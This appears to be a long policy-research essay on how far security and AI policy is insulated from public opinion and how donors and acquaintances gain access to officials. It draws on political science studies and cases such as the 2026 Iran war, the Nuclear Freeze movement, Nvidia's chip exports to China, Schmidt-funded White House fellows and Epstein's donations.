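Joshua Kertzer's work gives some reason to think that demographic background influences elites' views. Kertzer (2022) collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and checked whether the same change in a scenario shifted the two groups' responses by different amounts. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 11.7 per cent, showed a statistically significant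 difference. Elites and the public also held similar views on foreign policy once Kertzer allowed for demographic differences. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) concludes that elites argue from "their class and demographic biases" rather than from their expertise.

That goes a little too far. Experiments on elites tend to be small, so they can easily miss real differences. Kertzer's result also concerns how people think, not whom they listen to, and a president who reasons like the public can still ignore public opinion. But if opinions depend on who holds the job, programmes that help choose who gets it, such as Horizon's fellowships, could matter more than briefings.

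### Rich Americans and middle-income ones

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy changes of all kinds that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. They compared whether each change happened within four years with the wishes of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th income percentile and 43 interest groups. Affluent people and business groups had a substantial independent effect, while average citizens had little or none.

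This study measured the preferences of people at the 90th income percentile, not those of billionaires, although people often cite it as proof that billionaires run the country. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) gives the example of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. People at this income level mostly wanted what middle-income people wanted. The two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, so it is very hard to tell which group politicians were following.

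Gilens had tried to solve this by looking only at policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 points. Enns shows that this creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears when the sets are combined. Suppose that when the rich like a proposal more than the poor do, it passes 30 per cent of the time if 30 per cent of poor people support it, and 40 per cent of the time if half do. When the rich like a proposal less than the poor do, it passes 20 per cent of the time if half of poor people support it, and 30 per cent of the time if 70 per cent do. In both sets, support from the poor helps a proposal pass. But in a combined set with equal numbers of each, the pass rate is 30 per cent at every level of support from the poor, as if they had no influence.

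In the same example, the rich appear to have an advantage. When half of poor people support a proposal, it is twice as likely to pass if the rich like it more. Enns doubts that this is really an advantage, because the pattern also includes proposals that most affluent people did not support. In 1981, 24 per cent of affluent people and 12 per cent of the low-income group wanted to supply weapons to Communist China. Someone else, perhaps much richer or better organised, may have been pushing for such policies.

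Enns concludes that the data cannot separate the income groups. When he treated the public as a whole, its opinions predicted policy at least as well as business groups' opinions did. His earlier paper, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that policy ends up about where the middle class would want it. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that agreeing with an outcome is different from having influence over it. Gilens is right, because the middle class may get the policy it wants only when more influential people want the same thing, which matters in practice once the two groups disagree.

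Gilens and Page's dispute with Enns settles less about security policy than people citing either side imply. The average business group in the data took a position on fewer than 5 per cent of the 295 foreign policy questions, so the finding about business rests mainly on domestic issues. Enns thinks the very rich probably have undue influence, but neither he nor Gilens and Page could test that with this data.

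### What an experiment on legislators found

Random assignment avoids the problem of groups that agree with each other. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a security crisis and randomly varied the information they gave each member about public opinion. Legislators were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it. They also expected serious political consequences for going against the public.

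The researchers then tested whether voters would punish or reward parties and candidates for their security policies. Citizens in Israel and the United States evaluated parties or candidates with randomly varied features. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

This experiment is the best evidence that public opinion can change a security decision, because the legislators differed only in what the researchers had told them. It is weaker evidence about an American president. Israelis live close to their wars and most have to serve in the army, so their legislators have unusual reason to care what voters think about the use of force. The experiment also gave legislators a clear picture of public opinion before they decided, whereas a president may expect to shape public opinion afterwards.

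Republican opinion on Venezuela changed quickly in January 2026. The share of Republicans who supported using force to overthrow President Nicolás Maduro rose from 44 per cent before American forces seized him to 78 per cent afterwards. The share who thought President Trump should ask Congress first fell from 58 to 21 per cent within days. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders reports these figures in *Trump might start a war with Iran. Can anyone stop him?* (Good Authority, 2026).

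### Presidents and the people around them

Saunders's book *The Insiders' Game* (2024) argues that leaders deciding on war bargain mainly with other elites. New Books Network's *Elizabeth N. Saunders, "The Insiders' Game"* identifies the elites who matter as presidential advisers, legislators and military officers. An adviser who disagrees can speak out, warn friends in Congress or resign. A president worried about this will change the plan, or give the adviser something else, to keep their support.

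The bargaining can restrain a president. According to Karlin and Burrows in *Elizabeth Saunders' "The Insiders' Game"*, President Reagan ordered wider rules for using force after Hezbollah bombed the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, killing 241 American servicemen. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, apparently did not carry out the order, and Reagan withdrew the Marines early the next year. In 2018 the Pentagon, under James Mattis, led the resistance to a limited strike on North Korea. The White House dropped its nominee for ambassador to South Korea, Victor Cha, who had opposed the strike, but it also shelved the strike.

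Insiders can also push a president to escalate a war. In 2009 President Obama preferred a small counterterrorism mission in Afghanistan to the large campaign his generals wanted. He compromised by sending 30,000 more troops and setting a date to start bringing them home, largely to keep the support of the military and his defence secretary, Robert Gates.

In each of these cases the people with leverage already held office. Mara Karlin, who worked for six defence secretaries, suggests a harder test of the theory. In late 2006 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank funded by private donations, produced a report recommending more troops for Iraq and had Jack Keane, a retired general, present it. President Bush sent more troops the following month. The institute's donors, however, could not have given Keane a general's standing with the White House. Presidents can also overrule insiders.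 Mathew Burrows, a former CIA analyst, points to the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy refused to bomb the missile sites although a former secretary of state and the head of the Air Force urged him to.

### The test in Iran

On 23 February 2026, Saunders predicted that Congress, voters and advisers would not stop Trump from attacking Iran. Trump had filled his second administration with loyalists, and Saunders could not identify anyone cautious he would listen to. The United States and Israel attacked five days later.

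The Venezuelan pattern did not repeat in the Iran war. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed the main American polls from the war's first two months and found no majority for it in any of them. Support was highest in a Fox News poll at the very start, which showed an even split. In a CNN poll from the same days, 62 per cent said Trump should need congressional approval for further military action and 23 per cent said he should not. By 20 April, support had fallen to 31 per cent in YouGov's polling. Most modern American wars have begun with broad public support, according to Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war*, but this one was unpopular before it started.

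A president began a major war against the wishes of most of the public. That is strong evidence that the initial decision was insulated from public opinion, but weaker evidence about what came later, because opinion did reach some legislators. *Will Public Opinion Pressure Lawmakers to Vote on Iran?*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that as the war stayed unpopular, four Republican senators argued that Congress should vote on whether to continue it. Other Republicans hesitated to vote on it so close to the midterm elections, which is also a response to voters.

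In a CNN poll, only 27 per cent of respondents said the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy before attacking Iran. Ramsay and Gallagher found that a majority either favoured or were unsure about an agreement that let Iran keep its enriched uranium. Counting unsure respondents with supporters is generous, but the result suggests that voters would have given negotiators some room to compromise.

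The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reach officials through expert networks. Advisers chosen for loyalty have less reason to pass on objections from an outsider, even one they know well. A foundation may also spend ten years helping its grantees get to know officials, and the next president may then replace those officials with people who don't respond to the grantees.

### Guardians of the bomb

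The political scientist Robert Dahl thought nuclear weapons were an especially hard case for democracy. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he contrasted democracy with guardianship, the idea, dating back to Plato, that people with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. He argued that Americans had drifted into guardianship in nuclear strategy without ever voting for it.

Dahl accepted that most citizens did not understand nuclear strategy, but he argued that the guardians lacked the right sort of knowledge too. A physicist can estimate how many people a strike would kill, and an officer can say whether it would destroy its targets. Whether to threaten so many deaths to protect an ally is a moral question, and neither has any special authority on it. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens might study an issue for a year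 and then announce their view. Such a panel would still need experts to teach it, and someone would have to choose those experts.

In *The Button* (2020), William Perry, the former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, then policy director at Ploughshares, argue that nuclear planners, weapons contractors, legislators and think tanks all protect existing policy. Senators from the states that host land-based missiles, for example, have worked together for years to keep them. But Collina worked for a donor that wanted fewer weapons, and an advocate who keeps losing has some incentive to describe the other side as an entrenched interest.

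An episode in 2016 supports part of their claim. President Obama considered declaring that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that the secretaries of state, defence and energy all objected, and Obama made no such declaration. Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, had studied the Soviet arsenal with Carnegie funding, and Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, later ran NTI. Perry, Carter's old colleague, supported the idea. Donors had helped build this network, but its members disagreed about making a declaration, and their access did not enable donors who wanted one to secure it.

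Outsiders have sometimes got further by bypassing security officials and appealing to the public. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Freeze campaign that followed drew as many as a million people to a rally in New York on 12 June 1982. That November, freeze measures passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected one that autumn.

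Neither superpower adopted the freeze. The movement's effects were indirect, and historians disagree about how large they were. Reagan, who had attacked the campaign, began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". His national security adviser Robert McFarlane later told the historian Lawrence Wittner that the White House had seen the movement as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and to Reagan's re-election. In 1985 Congress capped the number of new MX missiles at 50, half what Reagan wanted, though disputes over where to put them had also weakened support. Mikhail Gorbachev contributed at least as much as the movement did to the arms treaty of 1987.

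Even so, the nuclear freeze movement is hard to explain if nuclear policy is closed to the public. Elections and the budget gave ordinary voters some influence over nuclear planners. Money also helped the movement. Harold Willens, a wealthy businessman, led the campaign for California's freeze measure, but he still needed millions of Californians to vote for it.

### AI policy and the polls

In AI, experts and the public disagree about the technology but not much about regulation. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Yet 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public worried more about too little government regulation than too much.

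Support for rules was even broader in a 2025 Gallup survey, in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in AI. A sponsor with those interests had little reason to look for support for slower development, which makes the result more believable. However, the question did not name any particular rule, and people often like safety rules in general more than a specific bill. In November 2026, voters rejected nearly all the actual proposals on data centres that were put to them.

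The federal government moved the other way. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Experts as a group had no more success than voters in getting the policies they wanted, so officials were not simply following experts over the public. The White House's AI advisers came from venture capital and held firm views of their own. Perhaps the industry persuaded the administration, or perhaps the president chose people who already agreed with him.

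In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors and state attorneys general, who did not want to lose their powers, helped bring this about, and public opinion may have helped too. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI models the same year. Donors and voters who want AI safeguards therefore have a better chance in state capitals and Congress than in a White House that has made up its mind.

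### The case for keeping the public out

Defenders of insulation cite the need for secrecy, speed and expertise. Page and Jacobs trace the argument to mid-century writers. Walter Lippmann called public opinion "a dangerous master of decisions when the stakes are life and death". The diplomat George Kennan thought it emotional and easily misled, and the scholar Hans Morgenthau thought the public wanted quick results at the expense of the future.

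The need for speed is a good reason to insulate security decisions from public debate in a few cases. A president warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, but a decision to build a submarine that will patrol until the 2080s does not have to be made that quickly. The need for secrecy also justifies insulating only some decisions. Publishing the route of the convoy that took uranium out of Vinca would have endangered it, but the broader policy of removing such material could survive a public debate. The officials who decide what to keep secret also benefit when secrecy hides their mistakes.

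Defenders of insulation have a point about how little the public knows. In a 2012 survey that Karlin and Burrows cite from Saunders's book, only 8 per cent of respondents could say how many American combat troops were in Iraq. Page and Jacobs reply that voters can take cues from better-informed people, and that individual errors cancel out in a large population if they are independent. They found that the public's broad goals, such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, had stayed steady for decades, without the wild swings Morgenthau feared.

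But people's errors are correlated when everyone hears the same misleading message. In 2003 a Washington Post poll found that about seven in ten Americans thought Saddam Hussein had probably been personally involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials had far better information and still went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Neither group has earned complete deference, but the public's record is better on broad aims, and officials' knowledge is most useful for deciding how to achieve them.

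Private funding further weakens the argument from expertise, which assumes that officials who ignore the public will hear the best experts instead. Because of perspective filtering, officials may hear mainly the experts whom a few donors chose to support.

### Who is shut out in each case

The word "insulated" covers quite different situations, and most of the evidence concerns only one part of the policy process.

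| Evidence | Who had little influence | Who seems to have had some |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobs and Page, foreign policy officials | The public, in most conditions | Business leaders and experts, unless they simply think like officials |
| Gilens and Page, all policy, as corrected by Enns | Nobody clearly | The public and business groups |
| Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, Israeli legislators | Not tested | Voters |
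| Kertzer, paired experiments | Not tested | Not tested; elites and citizens mostly respond alike |
| Saunders, American wars | Voters, most of the time | Advisers, legislators and officers |
| Iran, 2026 | Voters and Congress, at the start | The president's own circle |
| Nuclear Freeze, 1980s | Activists, on the freeze itself | Voters, through Congress and elections |
| Federal AI policy, 2025 | Most voters and AI experts, at the White House | State officials and possibly voters, in the Senate |

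Jacobs and Page found that experts mattered among the middle-ranking officials and members of Congress who filled in the surveys, so a donor who works through experts should do best with them. These people draft options and write budgets. Carnegie's 1991 briefings on Soviet weapons were for senators, at a time when the White House was offering little leadership. A decision to go to war is much harder to influence from outside, especially when a president wants only agreement from the people in the room.

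## Whether money and acquaintance open doors

Officials who draft options and write budgets have time to meet only a small fraction of the people who want to see them. Many people assume that donors get meetings ahead of everyone else. This is hard to test, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like meeting people who agree with them. A donor and a senator may therefore meet often even if the money makes no difference.

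### An experiment with 191 congressional offices

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which offices heard about the donations. In the summer of 2013 they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 House districts, the group found about a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to meet their representative's office. The representatives all belonged to the same party, and none had cosponsored the bill.

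CREDO emailed each office to ask for half an hour with the representative or, failing that, a senior aide. It described the visitors as local campaign donors to 64 randomly chosen offices and as local constituents to the other 127. The emails were otherwise identical, and everyone who wanted a meeting was in fact a donor. CREDO's staff answered the offices' questions from a script so that they would treat both groups the same way.

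| Who agreed to attend | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" | Chance of so large a gap if the label made no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether an office agreed to a meeting, but a large effect on who attended. Senior officials agreed to come in 12 of the 64 offices that heard about donations and in 7 of the 127 that did not. With numbers this small, the true gap could be much larger or smaller, though there probably was one. The result for representatives themselves compares only five offices with three.

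The email did not claim that the visitors had donated to this particular representative. Kalla and Broockman infer that someone who hands that representative a large cheque in person would do at least as well, which seems reasonable.

The experiment cannot show why the label worked. An office might hope for a donation or want to discourage a gift to an opponent, which is close to what reformers fear about Leading the Future. It might also assume that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill. Only some of these motives involve a trade, but all of them leave a constituent who cannot afford to give with less access.

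The experiment also does not show that access changed any decision. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, an equal proportion of each group, and several of them had never answered the email. The House did not vote on the bill.

In another experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how local governments in five states responded to freedom of information requests. They found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The two results are compatible, because the law requires a city clerk to answer a records request, while a chief of staff can decide whom to see. Money may matter mostly where officials have that kind of choice.

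These findings apply most directly to people who give to campaigns, such as Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei. They apply less directly to foundations, which are not allowed to back candidates, though a foundation's founder can do so as a private citizen.

### Executives at the White House

The Obama administration published records of most visitors to the White House. Brown and Huang (2017), in *All the President's Friends*, matched the names against those of top executives at about 1,500 large American companies. In the later, published version, they counted 2,401 meetings between 2009 and 2015.

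Companies that had contributed more to Obama's campaigns were more likely to have White House visits. In the 2017 version of Brown and Huang's paper, moving from the bottom quarter of companies by contributions to the top quarter was associated with a 2.4 percentage point increase in the chance of a visit in a given year, compared with an average chance of 11.4 per cent. Brown and Huang present this only as a correlation. Visits were also more common among companies that were larger, lobbied more or held more government contracts, and such companies have more business to discuss at the White House whether or not they donate.

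The most frequent visitor was David Cote of Honeywell, who came 30 times. Honeywell runs the Kansas City plant that makes non-nuclear parts for American warheads, but it also makes jet engines and thermostats, and Cote was active in debates about the federal budget. The records list each meeting's time and host but not its subject, so they don't show whether warheads were discussed.

Brown and Huang used share prices to estimate what the meetings were worth. From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, the visiting company's shares rose 0.38 per cent more than the market's movements would predict. This extra rise was 0.51 per cent for companies that had given more to Obama than to his opponent, and 0.27 per cent for the others. For a company worth $50 billion, 0.38 per cent is $190 million.

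Two of the study's results suggest that the timing of White House visits does not fully explain the rise in visitors' share prices, even if some companies visit when their business is improving anyway. Shares did not rise significantly around cancelled visits. And when Donald Trump unexpectedly won the 2016 election, companies with access to the Obama White House lost about 0.7 per cent against similar companies within three days, apparently because investors thought those companies had lost something valuable. Some of them may have had more to fear from Trump's policies, although Brown and Huang allowed for differences in lobbying, donations and government contracts.

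This study comes closer to measuring government decisions than the experiment on Congress does. After the meetings, the visiting companies won more government contracts than comparable companies did, and regulators seem to have treated them more favourably. But the visits were not random, and an official might invite an executive because the government already plans to buy from the company. The extra contracts account for only about 11 per cent of the share price gain that Brown and Huang estimated in 2017. The rest reflects other benefits that investors expected and may have overestimated.

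### When a lobbyist's senator leaves

Acquaintance is hard to separate from expertise. A former Senate aide who becomes a lobbyist knows a senator personally and understands how the Senate works, and a client might be paying for either. If the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses that contact in the Senate but keeps the expertise.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare lobbyists before and after a senator they had worked for left office. Their revenue fell by 24 per cent on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. This revenue includes every contract that named the lobbyist, so the fall is not the same as a pay cut.

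The timing makes the result convincing. Revenue showed no clear decline before the senator left, fell sharply in the next six months, and was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. A gradual loss of skill would not produce that pattern. Some of what the lobbyist lost may still have been knowledge, though, because understanding how one senator thinks is of little use after that senator leaves.

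The size of the loss also depended on the senator's committee. In Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' 2011 version, lobbyists lost 36 per cent of their revenue when the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee, 31 per cent when the senator sat on Appropriations, and no detectable amount when the senator sat on neither. The sample was too small to examine the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees separately, so it is unclear whether clients would pay a similar premium for access to the senators who deal with arms treaties. The Appropriations result is relevant to both fields because that committee helps set the budgets for warheads and for testing AI models.

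Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had no direct evidence that clients got better laws for their money. Clients evidently valued the connection, and so many of them probably wouldn't have kept paying for something useless, but they may have been paying for reassurance.

Donors who invest in relationships face the same risk. Nunn and Lugar, the two senators whose acquaintance was so useful to Carnegie in 1991, left the Senate in 1997 and 2013 respectively.

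### Three rich men and their access

Averages cannot show what a particular person got. The records are unusually good for Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, whose philanthropy helped pay White House staff, and for Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026. They are also extensive for Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, who cultivated scientists and diplomats. In each case, the evidence differs for payments, meetings, changes of mind and decisions.

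| | Schmidt and the White House science office | Huang and chip exports to China | Epstein and nonproliferation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | Established, through a pooled fund | A gift to a White House building project reported, with no known link to the decision | Established for universities and a think tank |
| Meeting | Established for staff he helped fund, but not for policy talks with Schmidt himself | Established, by Huang's own account | Established for scientists and at least one senior diplomat |
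| Persuasion | Not established | Claimed by Huang on the price, not established on whether to sell | Not established |
| Decision | Some staff placements, but no policy decision | Established: the government approved sales | None established |

### Schmidt and the science office

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, has a small budget and has long borrowed experts whose salaries other organisations pay. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, through which Schmidt and his wife gave away money, had indirectly paid some of them.

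Schmidt Futures was a limited liability company and could not sponsor officials under the law that also covers Horizon's fellows, so it contributed to a fund at the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that could. Grassley (2023), a Republican senator, described the best-documented example in a letter to the office, drawing on Politico's reporting. In August 2021 a senior official there wrote in an email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Aidinoff's fellowship at the office ended after six weeks, when he became its acting chief of staff, so the money helped bring him in but did not pay for the senior job.

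Critics were concerned because Schmidt had a financial interest in what the office did. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, lists his holdings, including a defence contractor specialising in AI, and reports that the office's lawyers urged another member of staff to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures. Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, told Politico, as quoted in The Daily Beast, that the office's legal team had noticed "a large number of staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures". She later filed a whistleblower complaint. Her alarm carries more weight than an outside critic's because her job was to spot conflicts of interest, but it is evidence of a risk and not of a changed policy.

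Schmidt Futures replied in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) that it was one of 20 contributors to the fund, that a neutral party administered the fund, and that it had no control over appointments. It added that Politico had given no example of a policy decision made by its staff. The White House also denied that Schmidt or the federation influenced policy, according to InfluenceWatch.

The reply about the fund probably understates Schmidt's role. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* cites an article that credits Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to set up the project that placed the fellows. It also identifies a fellow at the Education Department who used the title "Schmidt Impact Fellow". The official's email shows that people inside the government thought of the money as Schmidt's.

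The reply about policy is stronger. Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows in federal agencies, and it argues that many of their jobs matched Schmidt's investments. At least six fellows, for example, worked on clean energy, an industry in which Schmidt had invested. But Schmidt's technology investments are so varied that almost any technical job in government will overlap with them. The overlap is a good reason to keep a fellow away from certain decisions. To show influence, critics would need to find a decision that a fellow changed in Schmidt's favour, and they have not named one.

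Schmidt had chaired a federal commission on AI until 2021, so he had other ways to be heard, which makes it harder to know what the salaries added. They may mainly have bought goodwill, because a short-staffed office has reason to stay on good terms with a donor who can help pay for its next hire.

### Huang and the chips

Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that AI companies use, and the US government restricts their sale to China to slow Chinese military and AI development. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that sales could resume, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from their chip sales to China.

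By the end of 2025 the administration had also approved sales of the much more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers. Huang negotiated the export rule with Trump in person, an opportunity few companies get. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Huang told members of the House in December 2026 that Trump had asked for half the proceeds, Huang had offered 15 per cent, and they had settled on 25.

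Huang's account is good evidence that the meeting happened, and some evidence that he persuaded Trump to accept a smaller share. It does not show that he persuaded Trump to allow the sales. Trump may not have needed much convincing, since he opened by asking for half the money and, according to Huang, already saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States".

Huang made an argument as well as an offer, and Trump might have found the argument convincing on its merits. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang has said export restrictions help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market, while Amodei opposes selling powerful chips to China at all. Both have commercial reasons for their views, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

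Trade policy is another possible explanation. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington and Beijing negotiated the licensing arrangement, so Trump may have wanted something from China in return. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in 2025 that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". His complaint would apply whether Trump was bargaining with Beijing or with Nvidia.

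YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026) puts Nvidia's donation to the new White House ballroom at $25 million, but found no agreement in the filings linking the gift to the chip decision. YAC News is a small outlet, and the figure needs better confirmation. Even if the figure is right, it would not show whether the gift affected the decision, only that Nvidia gave money to a project the president cared about while it wanted a valuable favour from him. The government's 25 per cent share is a separate matter because it was an open condition of the sales.

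Once Trump had decided, the export officials had to carry out the policy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that licenses exports, pressed staff to speed up approvals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) cites records that a House committee released in November 2026, which show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. An expert who briefed the bureau's staff on the risks would have been speaking to people with little power to refuse.

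Yet few of these chips reached China. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Huang could negotiate with Trump, but he also needed approval from Beijing, which required its own import licences. In August the Chinese government let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries, but most of the chips each company could buy under American licences had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

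The arrangement stalled in November 2026. Huang resigned as chief executive, and the following week the government issued new export rules. The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter, but Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

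Nobody can say how much Huang's personal access had been keeping the sales going. The arrangement he had negotiated stopped working within days of his departure, which invites comparison with a lobbyist whose senator leaves office. But the new rules came out in the same period, and Chinese demand was already uncertain.

### Epstein's gifts and introductions

Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution, and died in a New York jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. He gave money to scientists, introduced them to other rich people, and used those connections to meet more scientists and rich people. Many people appear in his calendars and letters, including some he only hoped to meet, and appearing there is not evidence of wrongdoing.

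A Harvard inquiry published in 2020 found that the university had accepted $9.1 million from Epstein between 1998 and 2008, including $6.5 million for a research programme on the mathematics of evolution. In 2005 the psychology department made him a visiting fellow, although he lacked the usual academic qualifications. The professor who supported his application had received research money from him. Harvard refused his gifts after his conviction, but he visited the evolution programme's offices more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018.

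The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was less strict. Its own inquiry, conducted by a law firm, found that it had taken $850,000 from Epstein between 2002 and 2017, most of it after his conviction, and that he had visited the campus nine times from 2013 onwards. These are well-documented cases of a donor gaining access to scientists, but neither university was making security policy.

Epstein also had links to diplomacy. Terje Rød-Larsen, a Norwegian diplomat who had helped negotiate the Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians, resigned in 2020 as head of the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank that works closely with the United Nations. The Norwegian newspaper Dagens Næringsliv had reported that he took a personal loan of $130,000 from Epstein and that the institute had accepted donations from Epstein's foundations.

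Epstein's closest known connection to nonproliferation was William Burns, who helped lead the secret talks with Iran that preceded the 2015 nuclear agreement. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Epstein's calendar listed three meetings with Burns in 2014, when Burns was deputy secretary of state. The CIA, which Burns then led, said he had known Epstein only as a financial expert who offered general advice about moving to the private sector, and that the two had no relationship.

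None of these inquiries and reports shows that Epstein affected nonproliferation policy or tried to. The universities were investigating gifts and campus visits, so they had little reason to look for influence on policy. The Journal, which was investigating Epstein's contacts with powerful people, did not report that he and Burns had discussed Iran or nuclear weapons.

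## Whether funding changes what researchers say

Donors can also reach officials through the researchers whose work officials read. *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) examined stakeholder funding, or research money from organizations that stand to gain or lose from the policy being studied, in the nuclear field. Craig and Ruzicka had argued that institutions prosper if they support the existing nuclear order and struggle if they do not. Egeland and Pelopidas asked whether funding followed this pattern and whether it affected what analysts wrote.

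### Who pays for 45 think tanks

They took the top 40 think tanks in foreign policy and the top 40 in defence from a 2017 University of Pennsylvania ranking. Many appeared on both lists, which left 53. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one that worked mainly on corruption, then read the donor lists and annual reports of the other 45.

Egeland and Pelopidas counted a donor as a stakeholder if it was a company that helps make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, or a government that bases its security on nuclear deterrence. Of the 45 think tanks, 58 per cent listed money from such a company, 91 per cent from such a government and 56 per cent from both. Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that all 45 had at least one of these donors, but their percentages imply only about 42. The nine think tanks that belonged to such governments or had formal links to them may explain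 the difference.

The sums varied widely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, the top-ranked defence think tank, reported receiving between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 nuclear weapons companies in the 2018 financial year. RAND received more than $250 million from the US government. Other think tanks got only a small part of their budgets from stakeholders. Lockheed Martin gave to 14 of the 45 think tanks, more than any other company.

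The 91 per cent figure depends on a broad definition of an interested government. The definition covers 39 states, including all 29 NATO members at the time, so a Norwegian grant to Brookings counts as stakeholder funding, as does an American military contract with RAND. Even NTI has stakeholder funding by this definition, from Canada and the Netherlands. Egeland and Pelopidas defend the definition by citing their interviews, which indicated that money from America's allies can also discourage criticism of deterrence. But they found stakeholder money almost everywhere, so they had no comparison group of think tanks without it. They also could not tell whether a donation had gone to nuclear research or to a think tank's other work.

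### Censorship, self-censorship and filtering

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four grant managers in 2020 and 2021 to find out how funding affects research. Two of the grant managers had worked for governments that rely on deterrence, one for a weapons contractor and one for a foundation. From these interviews and earlier studies, they identified three ways funders influence research.

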